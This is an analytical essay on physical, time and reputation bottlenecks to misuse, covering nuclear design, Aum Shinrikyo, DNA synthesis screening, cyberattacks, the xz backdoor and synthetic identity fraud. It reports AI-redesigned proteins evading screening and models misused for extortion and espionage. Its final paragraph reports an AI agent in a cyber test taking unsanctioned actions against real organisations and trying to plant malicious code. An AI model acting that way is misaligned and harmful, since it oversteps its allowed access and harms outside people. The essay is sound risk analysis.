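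A newer kind of test looks at whether models can read laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that rarely appear in published papers. Recognising a common failure is one of the skills SecureBio expects to take weeks or months to learn. If a model can do it reliably from a photograph, a beginner needs less of that skill, but must still take the photograph at the right time and know that something might be wrong. No novices took part, so the test doesn't measure whether a beginner could produce the evidence the model reads.

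No trial of novices doing laboratory work with 2026 models appears to have reported results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest recent work, a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection, which developed Beam, acknowledges that this trial leaves out tacit knowledge, laboratory skill and troubleshooting, and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

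A repeat of the Active Site trial would be the most informative next experiment. The reanalysis implies that if newer models only corrected the choice of materials and method, and the same 60 people requested materials, at most about 25 of the 77 would succeed at cloning. A result well above that would mean that AI had also got more people started or improved their hands-on technique.

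## Materials, equipment and places

A harm pathway has a *physical-access* bottleneck when a person must possess, or be near, something scarce, guarded or conspicuous. The 153 novices in the Active Site trial started with a stocked laboratory and permission to use it, but someone attempting similar work alone would first have to find supplies, equipment and a place to work.

Some materials are scarce because little of them exists in usable form or because only a large plant can make them. The law restricts others that might not otherwise be rare, such as samples of dangerous pathogens, which many countries allow only approved laboratories to hold. Most laboratory and workshop supplies are ordinary when bought singly but look suspicious when gathered in one place. For example, a dozen drums of solvent outside a rented house with covered windows might prompt a neighbour to call the police.

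The reliability of these obstacles depends on what causes them. Industrial scarcity holds people back even when nobody is watching. Legal controls work only where the law applies and somebody enforces it, and being conspicuous hinders people only if a supplier, neighbour or police officer notices and acts. Schemes that involve no laboratory can also depend on a particular place, such as the "laptop farms" that make remote workers appear to be in another country.

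### A bomb on paper

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a physical bottleneck, because an American laboratory once tested the informational part separately. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published literature and the laboratory's computers. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, so that its members' reactions couldn't give anything away. Officials called the project the Nth Country Experiment because they worried about which country would get the bomb next.

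The work took about three person-years. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the laboratory considered the resulting design credible. According to one of the physicists, an experienced weapons designer told them the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

The staff member who edited the report put the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Unlike the wartime designers, they also already knew that a bomb was possible. Still, the experiment showed that secrecy about the design was a weak barrier to able people with time to read. It could not show how hard the weapon would have been to make, because nobody built it.

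The best evidence in the declassified records about obtaining materials is a cost estimate, in which the main expense was producing the plutonium. The plant would have cost about $60 million to build at 1960s prices, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Running it for a year would therefore have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the whole weapon design.

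Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are *fissile materials*, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains little of the form that weapons need, and plutonium has to come from a reactor, so a country needs a substantial industry to produce either material. Governments guard existing stocks, and international inspectors track many of them. In *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, Burr (2003) called access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive repeated that judgement in almost the same words in 2025.

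A good team's chance of producing a design, one of the probabilities multiplied together in the first section, was already high by 1967, so AI could raise it only a little. A weaker team might gain much more from AI at the design step and still have no plutonium. A group that hopes to obtain material somebody else has made faces a somewhat different barrier, since it has to get past guards and inspectors instead of paying for an industry to make the material. Decades later, Robert Selden, one of the three physicists, thought that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

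### Two programmes in one organisation

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had money, land, its own buildings and members with scientific degrees. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands.

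The standard case study is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of the group. The group's chemical and biological weapons programmes shared leaders, funds and premises, so none of these can explain by itself why only the chemical programme killed people.

The biological programme failed partly because of its starting material. Genetic analysis later matched the group's anthrax to a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease in people. More money or equipment would only have let the group produce more of this harmless strain. The group also lacked expertise, since it was working with bacteria and the scientist in charge had trained in virology. In the cloning task of the Active Site trial, a wrong choice of materials similarly looked like a failure of technique. Better advice might have exposed the group's mistake,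 but the group would then have needed a dangerous strain, which it may have been unable to get. The reasons for its failure with a bacterial toxin are less clear, and the surviving evidence doesn't show whether the material or the production was at fault.

In the chemical programme, the group made its agent at small scale, but the plant it built for mass production never worked as planned. Danzig and colleagues also found that the group had difficulty spreading both kinds of agent effectively. These constraints limited the number of deaths but did not prevent the attacks. In the notation of the first section, they reduced $h$, the average damage from a success, more than $P$, the chance of one.

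A chemical plant is also hard to hide. People living near the group's compound complained about smells in 1994, and on 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces nearby. The group then destroyed much of its stock, which probably reduced the scale of the subway attack. The authorities were wary of moving against a religious organisation and were slow to act. Despite months of warning, police did not raid the compound until two days after the attack.

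Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible than biological ones to groups of this kind. One group's history is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when its leader distorted its technical work. Danzig and colleagues also warn against being reassured by the group's failures, since it persisted through repeated accidents and setbacks.

Security experts nevertheless worry more about biology than about chemical attacks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts whose top concern was biology capable of causing a pandemic. The two judgements are compatible. The damage from a chemical depends on how much of it somebody makes and delivers, so shortages of material and equipment limit every attack. The damage from a disease that spreads from person to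 person depends less on the size of the original stock. The physical bottleneck may therefore make a biological attack less likely to succeed but do less to limit the damage if it does.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2022 a small American drug company showed how quickly software could produce the informational part of a chemical weapon. Its researchers normally used a machine-learning system to propose new medicines that weren't toxic. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of science, they made the system favour toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be at least as toxic.

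The demonstration is still a common example of the danger of AI. *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* (Hamzelou, 2026) cites it alongside recent warnings from the heads of AI companies. But Urbina and colleagues made none of the candidate molecules and did not assess whether anyone could. The toxicity of the new ones was a prediction, and anyone who wanted to use one of the candidates would still have needed ingredients, equipment and a way to work without being poisoned.

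Aum Shinrikyo had difficulty making and spreading sarin, which had been known since the 1930s. This suggests that a shortage of candidate agents was not the group's main obstacle. If production is the bottleneck, a list of 40,000 more candidates would not increase output. The list is more useful to an organisation that can make and test what is on it, which is more likely to be a state laboratory than a small group.

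The same difference between users matters for recent cases of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that the models only sped up access to knowledge and did not remove the need for physical work. That is reassuring about users with no laboratory. But Jetelina also notes that one case may have involved a state or military research group, and Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that the cases pointed to "state actors of concern". A state programme may already have the laboratory, samples and staff, so information may be what it lacks.

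### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers submit, then ship it to them. The business has grown quickly, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) values the market at $5.95 billion for 2026. As synthesis became cheaper, cost and technical difficulty gave less protection against misuse, so governments and companies began to add a deliberate obstacle by screening orders. They chose this step because an order is the point at which a sequence on a computer becomes physical genetic material, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). An American advisory board recommended focusing on this step as early as 2006.

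Screening software compares the ordered sequence with *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is and, when the software flags an order, whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, under British guidance providers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated information every 18 months. For some sequences, customers must also prove they are legally allowed to have them.

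Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, and the larger ones formed a consortium to share standards. Zakaria and colleagues point out that because screening is voluntary, a company that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery than its more careful competitors. They cite a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. That figure understates the share of orders that are screened, since large providers commonly screen and others may do so without advertising it. But Zakaria and colleagues argue that protection depends more on the least strict providers than on the average.

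Compulsory screening has had unusually broad support. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for it (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Many DNA companies also want a legal requirement, which would bind their competitors too.

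On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy to replace its 2024 framework, but the policy covers only recipients of federal life-sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. New machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

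The largest change is in who verifies compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government had relied mainly on suppliers' own statements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set standards for screening systems and verify that the systems meet them.

| Jurisdiction | Legal position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
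|---|---|---|
| United States, national policy | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers |
| United States, proposed laws | Bills before both houses of Congress, not yet passed | Nobody yet |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; it would cover all businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU |
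| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over other provisions on genetic modification | Nobody yet |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large providers follow the consortium's standards |

The American policy covers much, but not all, of the market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that they are not required to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act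 of 2026*, would instead direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations for the industry.

Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to affect companies well beyond the United States. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell to them would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that a requirement covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The new policy should have a smaller effect because it doesn't cover private customers.

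### When AI redesigns the sequence

DNA is a physical material, but screening orders for it is partly an informational task, because software has to recognise what the customer is asking for. AI can therefore weaken the screening without making the DNA any easier to produce.

In a *Science* paper of October 2025, summarised by the newsletter Decoding Bio, researchers led by a team at Microsoft used AI tools to design altered versions of proteins of concern, and found that screening software missed some of them. They worked with the companies that make and use such software to improve their systems, and Zakaria and colleagues report that major providers updated their methods as a result. The researchers designed the proteins only on computers and did not make them, so the results do not show how many would have functioned.

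Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reported a later test of the patched tools. Two of the four detected AI-redesigned sequences robustly, even under harder conditions than the US framework then required. The other two improved when upgraded. Horvitz took this as evidence that the tools were effective, but called for new approaches because design methods continue to change.

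Patching a gap in screening is better evidence that the screening is well maintained than that it will always work. Each improvement in design tools can require another round of testing, and the providers that most need the patches may not belong to any consortium. Zakaria and colleagues tested real providers and concluded that buyers can still get past current screening. NIST will do much of the testing, but its duties depend on available funds. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether the money would arrive, according to a *Science* news report quoted by Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

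### Are the materials already within reach?

Some specialists think discussions of physical barriers overstate how hard biological materials are to obtain. In 2006, according to Mehta and Hopkins, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. A fragment is far from a virus, but the purchase showed that a legitimate supplier could sell material it should have withheld. Since then, synthesis has become cheaper and community laboratories have gained access to the same suppliers as universities.

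Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, because synthesis is not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is somewhat more hopeful about screening. If companies extend it to all customers, Esvelt expects it to make synthetic DNA harder to get for skilled people acting alone.

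Limits on physical access protect least against people whose jobs give them that access. The FBI concluded that an American army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got the samples, equipment and training through lawful employment. Customer checks would not have flagged such a person, because they test whether an institution is legitimate.

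The task is still not easy for the average novice. Materials that a university department can get can be difficult for an outsider to collect, and as the Stepnogorsk case shows, even a state plant with samples and equipment may need years to use them successfully. Jetelina lists access to equipment among the unanswered questions about how much of the barrier is something other than knowledge. The answer may change if automated and remotely operated laboratories reduce the need to own equipment or be there to operate it.

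## Time that cannot be shortened

Someone with the materials, equipment and space for a project may still have to wait. *Working time* is the time people or machines spend reading, planning, writing and making things, and AI can often shorten it. *Waiting time* is the time a project spends waiting for something the worker can't hurry, such as a growing cell culture, a parcel in transit, an official's decision or an opponent's schedule.

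Some waits are harder to shorten than others. A laboratory can do little to make cells divide faster, but a customer can pay for express delivery and a permit office can hire more staff. Trust can also take time to build. The attacker behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years helping to maintain the free software before sabotaging it.

### What faster work can save

Suppose a baker takes ten months to open a shop. The baker spends four months on work, such as designing the shop and filling in forms, and six waiting for planning permission. If AI made the work instant, the baker would still wait six months, so the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast.

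Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the original time becomes $s$ times as fast, the speed-up of the whole project is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

For the baker, $p$ is 0.4:

| Speed of the work | Months until the shop opens | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 8 | 1.25 |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| 100 times as fast | 6.04 | 1.66 |
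| Instant | 6 | 1.67 |

Going from ten times as fast to instant saves only about twelve days.

The law treats the total wait as fixed, but better information can reduce the number of waits. Suppose the baker waited six months because the council rejected two applications before approving a third, and took two months over each. An adviser who got the form right the first time would save four months, even if the council worked no faster. If the rest of the work were also instant, the shop would open after two months, five times as fast as before. Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial, where the AI group needed fewer attempts at cell culture and finished sooner. Two months is a firm minimum for one application, but the need for repeated applications may partly reflect a lack of knowledge.

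### One attempt or many

*Latency* is how long one attempt takes from start to finish, and *throughput* is how many attempts finish in a given period. A company that opens 30 bakeries at once still waits six months for each of them. But if it starts a new one whenever one opens, it will finish five a month on average:

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{attempts in progress}}{\text{latency}} = \frac{30}{6} = 5$$

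This relation, known as Little's law, shows why a long delay can be weak protection. The delay postpones the first success but doesn't limit how many follow. AI may let one person manage 30 attempts at once instead of three, even if each attempt takes as long as before. But the attempts may compete for something scarce. If the council has only one planning officer, 30 applications will lengthen the wait for each.

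### The subversive trilemma

Serious cyberattacks have taken months or years to prepare. Maschmeyer explains this in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) by comparing hacking with older kinds of covert sabotage. In both, the attacker secretly uses a system that someone else designed and controls. The attacker has to learn how the system works and avoid discovery, since a victim who notices can usually shut the operation down.

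Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off among three things:

- *speed*, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect
- *intensity*, which covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are
- *control* over the target system and over the effects

A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Affecting more systems raises the risk that somebody will notice, and limiting the damage to chosen targets takes extra preparation. An attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control at once, so covert cyber operations tend to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much for a state. In a 2022 reply to a critic, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer added that these operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

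The evidence comes from five operations against Ukraine that Maschmeyer attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia:

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power, for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
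| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malicious software disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Similar software hit about 200 targets and did little lasting damage |

Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges that came to light in 2010, took about five years to develop.

NotPetya and BadRabbit are the best comparison because they shared most of their code. The hackers spent twice as long on BadRabbit, partly to limit its spread, and it did far less damage. The 2016 attack on the power grid fits the theory less well. It took the longest of the five to prepare, but a basic mistake in the software kept it from doing the damage it was capable of. Five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group, can illustrate the theory but can't establish how common the trade-off is.

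Maschmeyer also measures success by what a state gains, not by the harm to victims. By that measure NotPetya was a flawed operation, because it got out of its makers' control and brought sanctions on Russia, even though it cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can give up control and keep speed and intensity, so the trilemma does little to limit indiscriminate damage.

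### How much of the preparation was waiting?

The 2015 attack on the power grid has the most detailed timeline. The hackers found a way into the industrial control systems about five months after their first emails to employees. They needed another fourteen months to learn how to operate the equipment. They therefore seem to have spent most of the nineteen months learning, which AI might speed up.

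If the hackers had spent all fourteen months studying and AI had made that ten times as fast, the preparation would have taken 6.4 months, about a third of the actual time. If the study had been instant, the preparation would still have taken five months. But nobody outside the group knows how much of the time went to study and how much to waiting. The first five months must have included some work, and the hackers may have spent part of the other fourteen watching the system in use, working on other operations or choosing a date.

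In the election attack, by contrast, the hackers had little time, because Ukraine announced the vote unexpectedly in March 2014 and held it on 25 May. They overlooked the commission's backups. With faster reconnaissance they might have found them, and the attack could then have been both quick and better controlled. This is consistent with Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which holds "all else equal". An attacker who becomes much more capable can improve on all three together and still face a trade-off at the new level.

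A shorter preparation also leaves less time for anyone to discover it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of finding and stopping an operation in any month. An operation that takes nineteen months would survive about 38% of the time, and one that takes 6.4 months about 72% of the time. A faster attacker might be easier to notice, but shortening preparation could still nearly double the chance of success as well as bring the attack forward. Extra time helps defenders only if they act on what they find. In 2015 every affected power company discovered the intrusion months before the outage, but none reported it or acted on it.

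The preparations also overlapped. The times in the table for the four operations by the same group add up to 68 months, but the group carried out all four in under 42 months.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

AI raised attackers' throughput in two cases from 2025. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations in about a month. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers broke into only a few of the targets. Anthropic then took about ten days to map the campaign, ban the accounts and notify victims.

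These cases show that one small team can now have many break-ins under way at once, and that much of the labour in such attacks was working time. They don't directly test the trilemma, because thieves who copy files don't need to learn how to run a power station, and human criminals stole data quickly before they had AI. Neither case shows AI cutting years of preparation for physical sabotage to weeks.

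In February 2026, one group of attackers exploited a flaw in a remote-access product within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days (Greig, 2026). An AI agent had found the flaw for a security company. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published flaws and their fixes, which may be easier than discovering new flaws, but they did not establish that AI was responsible for the four-day turnaround.

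### When defenders have to wait

Delay also limits the people who repair software. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that counted them, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

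If attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, the number they exploit grows as more flaws are published. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 670 of 48,000 flaws, roughly the number published in 2025, and about 1,400 of 100,000. If attackers' capacity were capped, the number of exploited flaws would stay steady and the share would fall as more flaws were published.

Over a longer period the share has in fact fallen. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compares the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited with those published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. His figures imply that it was still about 1.8% in the second half of 2025, so the number of exploited flaws has probably grown by less than the doubling in the example above. Other counts also show exploitation growing, at different rates:

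| Count | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | 10% | 45% |
| US government list, year on year to October 2026 | 37% | 105% |
| Google, January to August 2026 against all of 2025 | From 127 to 141, in two-thirds of the time | Not comparable |

The figures for the government list come from the security group Cisco Talos, which Hinton (2026) quotes in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. By late November the year's additions to that list were up 45%, according to a count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

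Garrity's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication does look capped. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), even though far more flaws were available. Attackers may already have had as many as they could use, or most of the extra flaws may not have been worth using.

These numbers could still change, because exploitation often happens, or comes to light, months or years after publication. When publications surge, the ratio drops at once because the new flaws enter the total before attackers have had time to use them, but it may rise again later. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to being added to VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Even at 80 days, many exploited flaws from the autumn surge would not yet be on the list.

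The lag also might not matter much. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the increase in reported flaws to organisations clearing backlogs and to people examining software that nobody had checked closely before. Attackers may never exploit many of these flaws. However, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they give no sign that AI-found flaws are unusually harmless.

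### Between finding a flaw and repairing it

In May 2026 Anthropic launched a public ledger of flaws found by its model Claude, and put the total at 23,019. By the time of Garrity's report on the first half of the year, only 126 of these findings, about 0.5%, had led to a published record, and more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. Publication therefore lagged far behind discovery. The figures don't show how many flaws maintainers had repaired, since a repair can come before the public record, and some findings may have been mistaken or duplicates.

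AI can also help write the repairs. But a maintainer must still confirm that the flaw is real and check that the repair breaks nothing, and then every user has to install the repair. A hospital may have to wait for a night when it can safely switch a system off. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it can be in more danger than before. Garrity notes that US government guidance now recommends installing the most urgent repairs within three days. In the February case, a repair installed at that deadline would have been in place about a day before the first known attack.

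Specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the current situation favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. Garrity expects advanced models to help defenders more, because software producers can find flaws before attackers do. That advantage depends on how quickly the producer can respond. APNIC reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of problems within a single release cycle. A volunteer with thousands of users and no control over when they update can't respond in the same way. Cisco Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would give slower maintainers a chance to catch up. Until then, any attacker who independently finds an unrepaired flaw can still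 exploit it.

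## Accumulated history: reputation, credit and account age

*Accumulated history* is a record of past conduct that other people treat as evidence that someone can be trusted. Examples include a credit file, an online seller's ratings, and a programmer's contributions to a project over the years. Unlike growing a cell culture, building such a record requires other people to observe the conduct. Two years of loan payments help a borrower only if a lender was there to receive them.

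The age of an account is a much weaker kind of history, since it shows only that somebody registered a long time ago. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), who maintains open-source software (code that anyone can read and propose changes to), describes a contributor with almost no activity on GitHub, a large code-sharing site, from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. That left more than seven years with hardly any conduct for others to judge.

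### Why a good record is expensive to fake

Economists explain the value of such records with signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973 using the example of job applicants. An employer who can't see how able the applicants are can still learn something from a qualification, provided that able people find it easier to get. Likewise, a record of good conduct separates honest people from impostors when two conditions hold:

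$$c_h < V_h \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_i > V_i$$

Here $c_h$ and $c_i$ are what an honest person and an impostor give up to acquire the record, and $V_h$ and $V_i$ are what each expects to gain from it. Honest people usually give up little, because they acquire the record as a by-product. A family pays its electricity bill to keep the lights on, and a programmer repairs a tool because the fault was a nuisance at work. An impostor does these things only to build the record, and may be discovered at any time.

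Suppose a swindler expects to steal $10,000 after two years of good behaviour, and keeping up the pretence costs $500 a month. Two years of pretence cost $12,000, so the scheme loses money. If AI cuts the monthly cost to $50, the total falls to $1,200 and the scheme makes $8,800. The swindler still has to wait two years, but the wait made the scheme unprofitable only because each month was expensive. A longer wait would make it unprofitable again only if the victim required more than 16 years of good behaviour, which would also shut out most honest newcomers.

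A large enough prize makes a long pretence worthwhile, just as cheap upkeep does. Two years at $500 a month would cost $12,000, a trivial expense for a government that wanted access to thousands of computers.

Records also fail when an impostor takes over someone else's, because the effort this takes depends little on how long the record took to build. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives the example of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading malicious program that published harmful software releases from developers' own trusted accounts.

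### Two years of useful work on xz

The xz backdoor shows what building a record from nothing involves. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained xz, a free program for compressing files that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan joined the project and eventually added a backdoor, a hidden entrance that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public emails and code records:

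| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code) |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a change by Jia Tan for the first time |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| By the end of December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the code directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes an official release for the first time |
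| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and releases it |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovers it and warns the public |

Jia Tan earned direct access to xz within 14 months, then kept it for nearly 14 more before adding the backdoor. The second period probably improved Jia Tan's standing with the people who distribute xz, and it may have included technical preparation. Outsiders can't tell how much of it was waiting.

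Jia Tan did skilled work throughout, writing patches, planning releases, answering users and designing a backdoor that was hard to spot. An AI system could now do much of the routine work, but it could not have done much about the delays on Collin's side, such as the three months between the first patch and the first accepted change.

Collin decided to trust Jia Tan. In May 2022 Collin wrote that "my resources are too limited" and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June, under pressure from the complaining accounts, Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded people that xz was an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure worked. The pressure may well have hastened the handover, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before most of the complaints arrived. Jia Tan's useful work and Collin's exhaustion may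 have mattered more.

Trust was easier to win than the two years suggest, because one tired volunteer needed help. Such exhaustion may now be spreading. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. If large numbers of AI-written submissions wear maintainers out, AI could weaken this bottleneck even if nobody uses it to build a false reputation.

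Jia Tan's reputation got the backdoor into test versions of two major Linux systems, Debian and Fedora. But it didn't protect the backdoor once Freund examined how the software behaved, about five weeks after the first sabotaged release. A slow plan also gives the target more time to change, even if nobody suspects anything. In late February 2024, another programmer proposed a routine clean-up that would apparently have defeated the attack, and one security researcher speculated that this had made Jia Tan hurry.

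### Credit files for people who do not exist

Lenders face the same problem with invented borrowers. A *synthetic identity* is a fictitious person assembled from real and made-up personal details. FedPayments Improvement's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*, part of a Federal Reserve toolkit for the financial industry, explains that fraudsters may let accounts in these names mature to qualify for larger loans and higher credit limits. They then take the money and never repay it.

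Fraudsters don't always build up a history first. According to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025), they used synthetic identities during the pandemic to claim emergency benefits and loans. When that money ran out, they turned to opening accounts and behaving like normal customers before exploiting the relationship. This order suggests that the slow method was their second choice, and that closing a quick route can lead some offenders to switch to a slower one instead of stopping.

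Both Federal Reserve publications put losses from synthetic identities at about $35 billion for 2023. Both took the figure from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company, so it is a single estimate from a firm with a commercial interest in the problem. It covers all synthetic identity fraud, with or without AI. The total is also hard to measure because a default by an invented borrower looks much like one by a real borrower and, as FedPayments Improvement notes, lenders may have recorded some cases as ordinary credit losses.

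Generative AI makes the fraud easier to start. The Federal Reserve publications describe fraudsters using it to invent identities in bulk, produce realistic documents and imitate a live person on video. It can also revise a refused application and resubmit it.

The record of past borrowing still has to come from the credit system. FedPayments Improvement recommends that lenders look for corroborating evidence of an established history, such as credit, utility payments and phone numbers. The Boston Fed calls synthetic identities "shallow" compared with real people, who leave years of records with unrelated organisations, including fishing licences. To build a similar history, an impostor would have to satisfy many record keepers over the same years.

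Depth is an imperfect test because many honest people also have shallow records. An 18-year-old or a recent immigrant may have no more history than an invented person. Lenders that want these customers have to accept some risk on thin files, which gives a patient fraudster a way to start. The test also gets weaker as a false identity ages. Neither Federal Reserve publication reports what share of AI-assisted identities survive long enough to be worth exploiting, a figure that would show how well the bottleneck works.

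### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project within a couple of days, using accounts that had no history. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces that model's actions to nine of its 43 runs.

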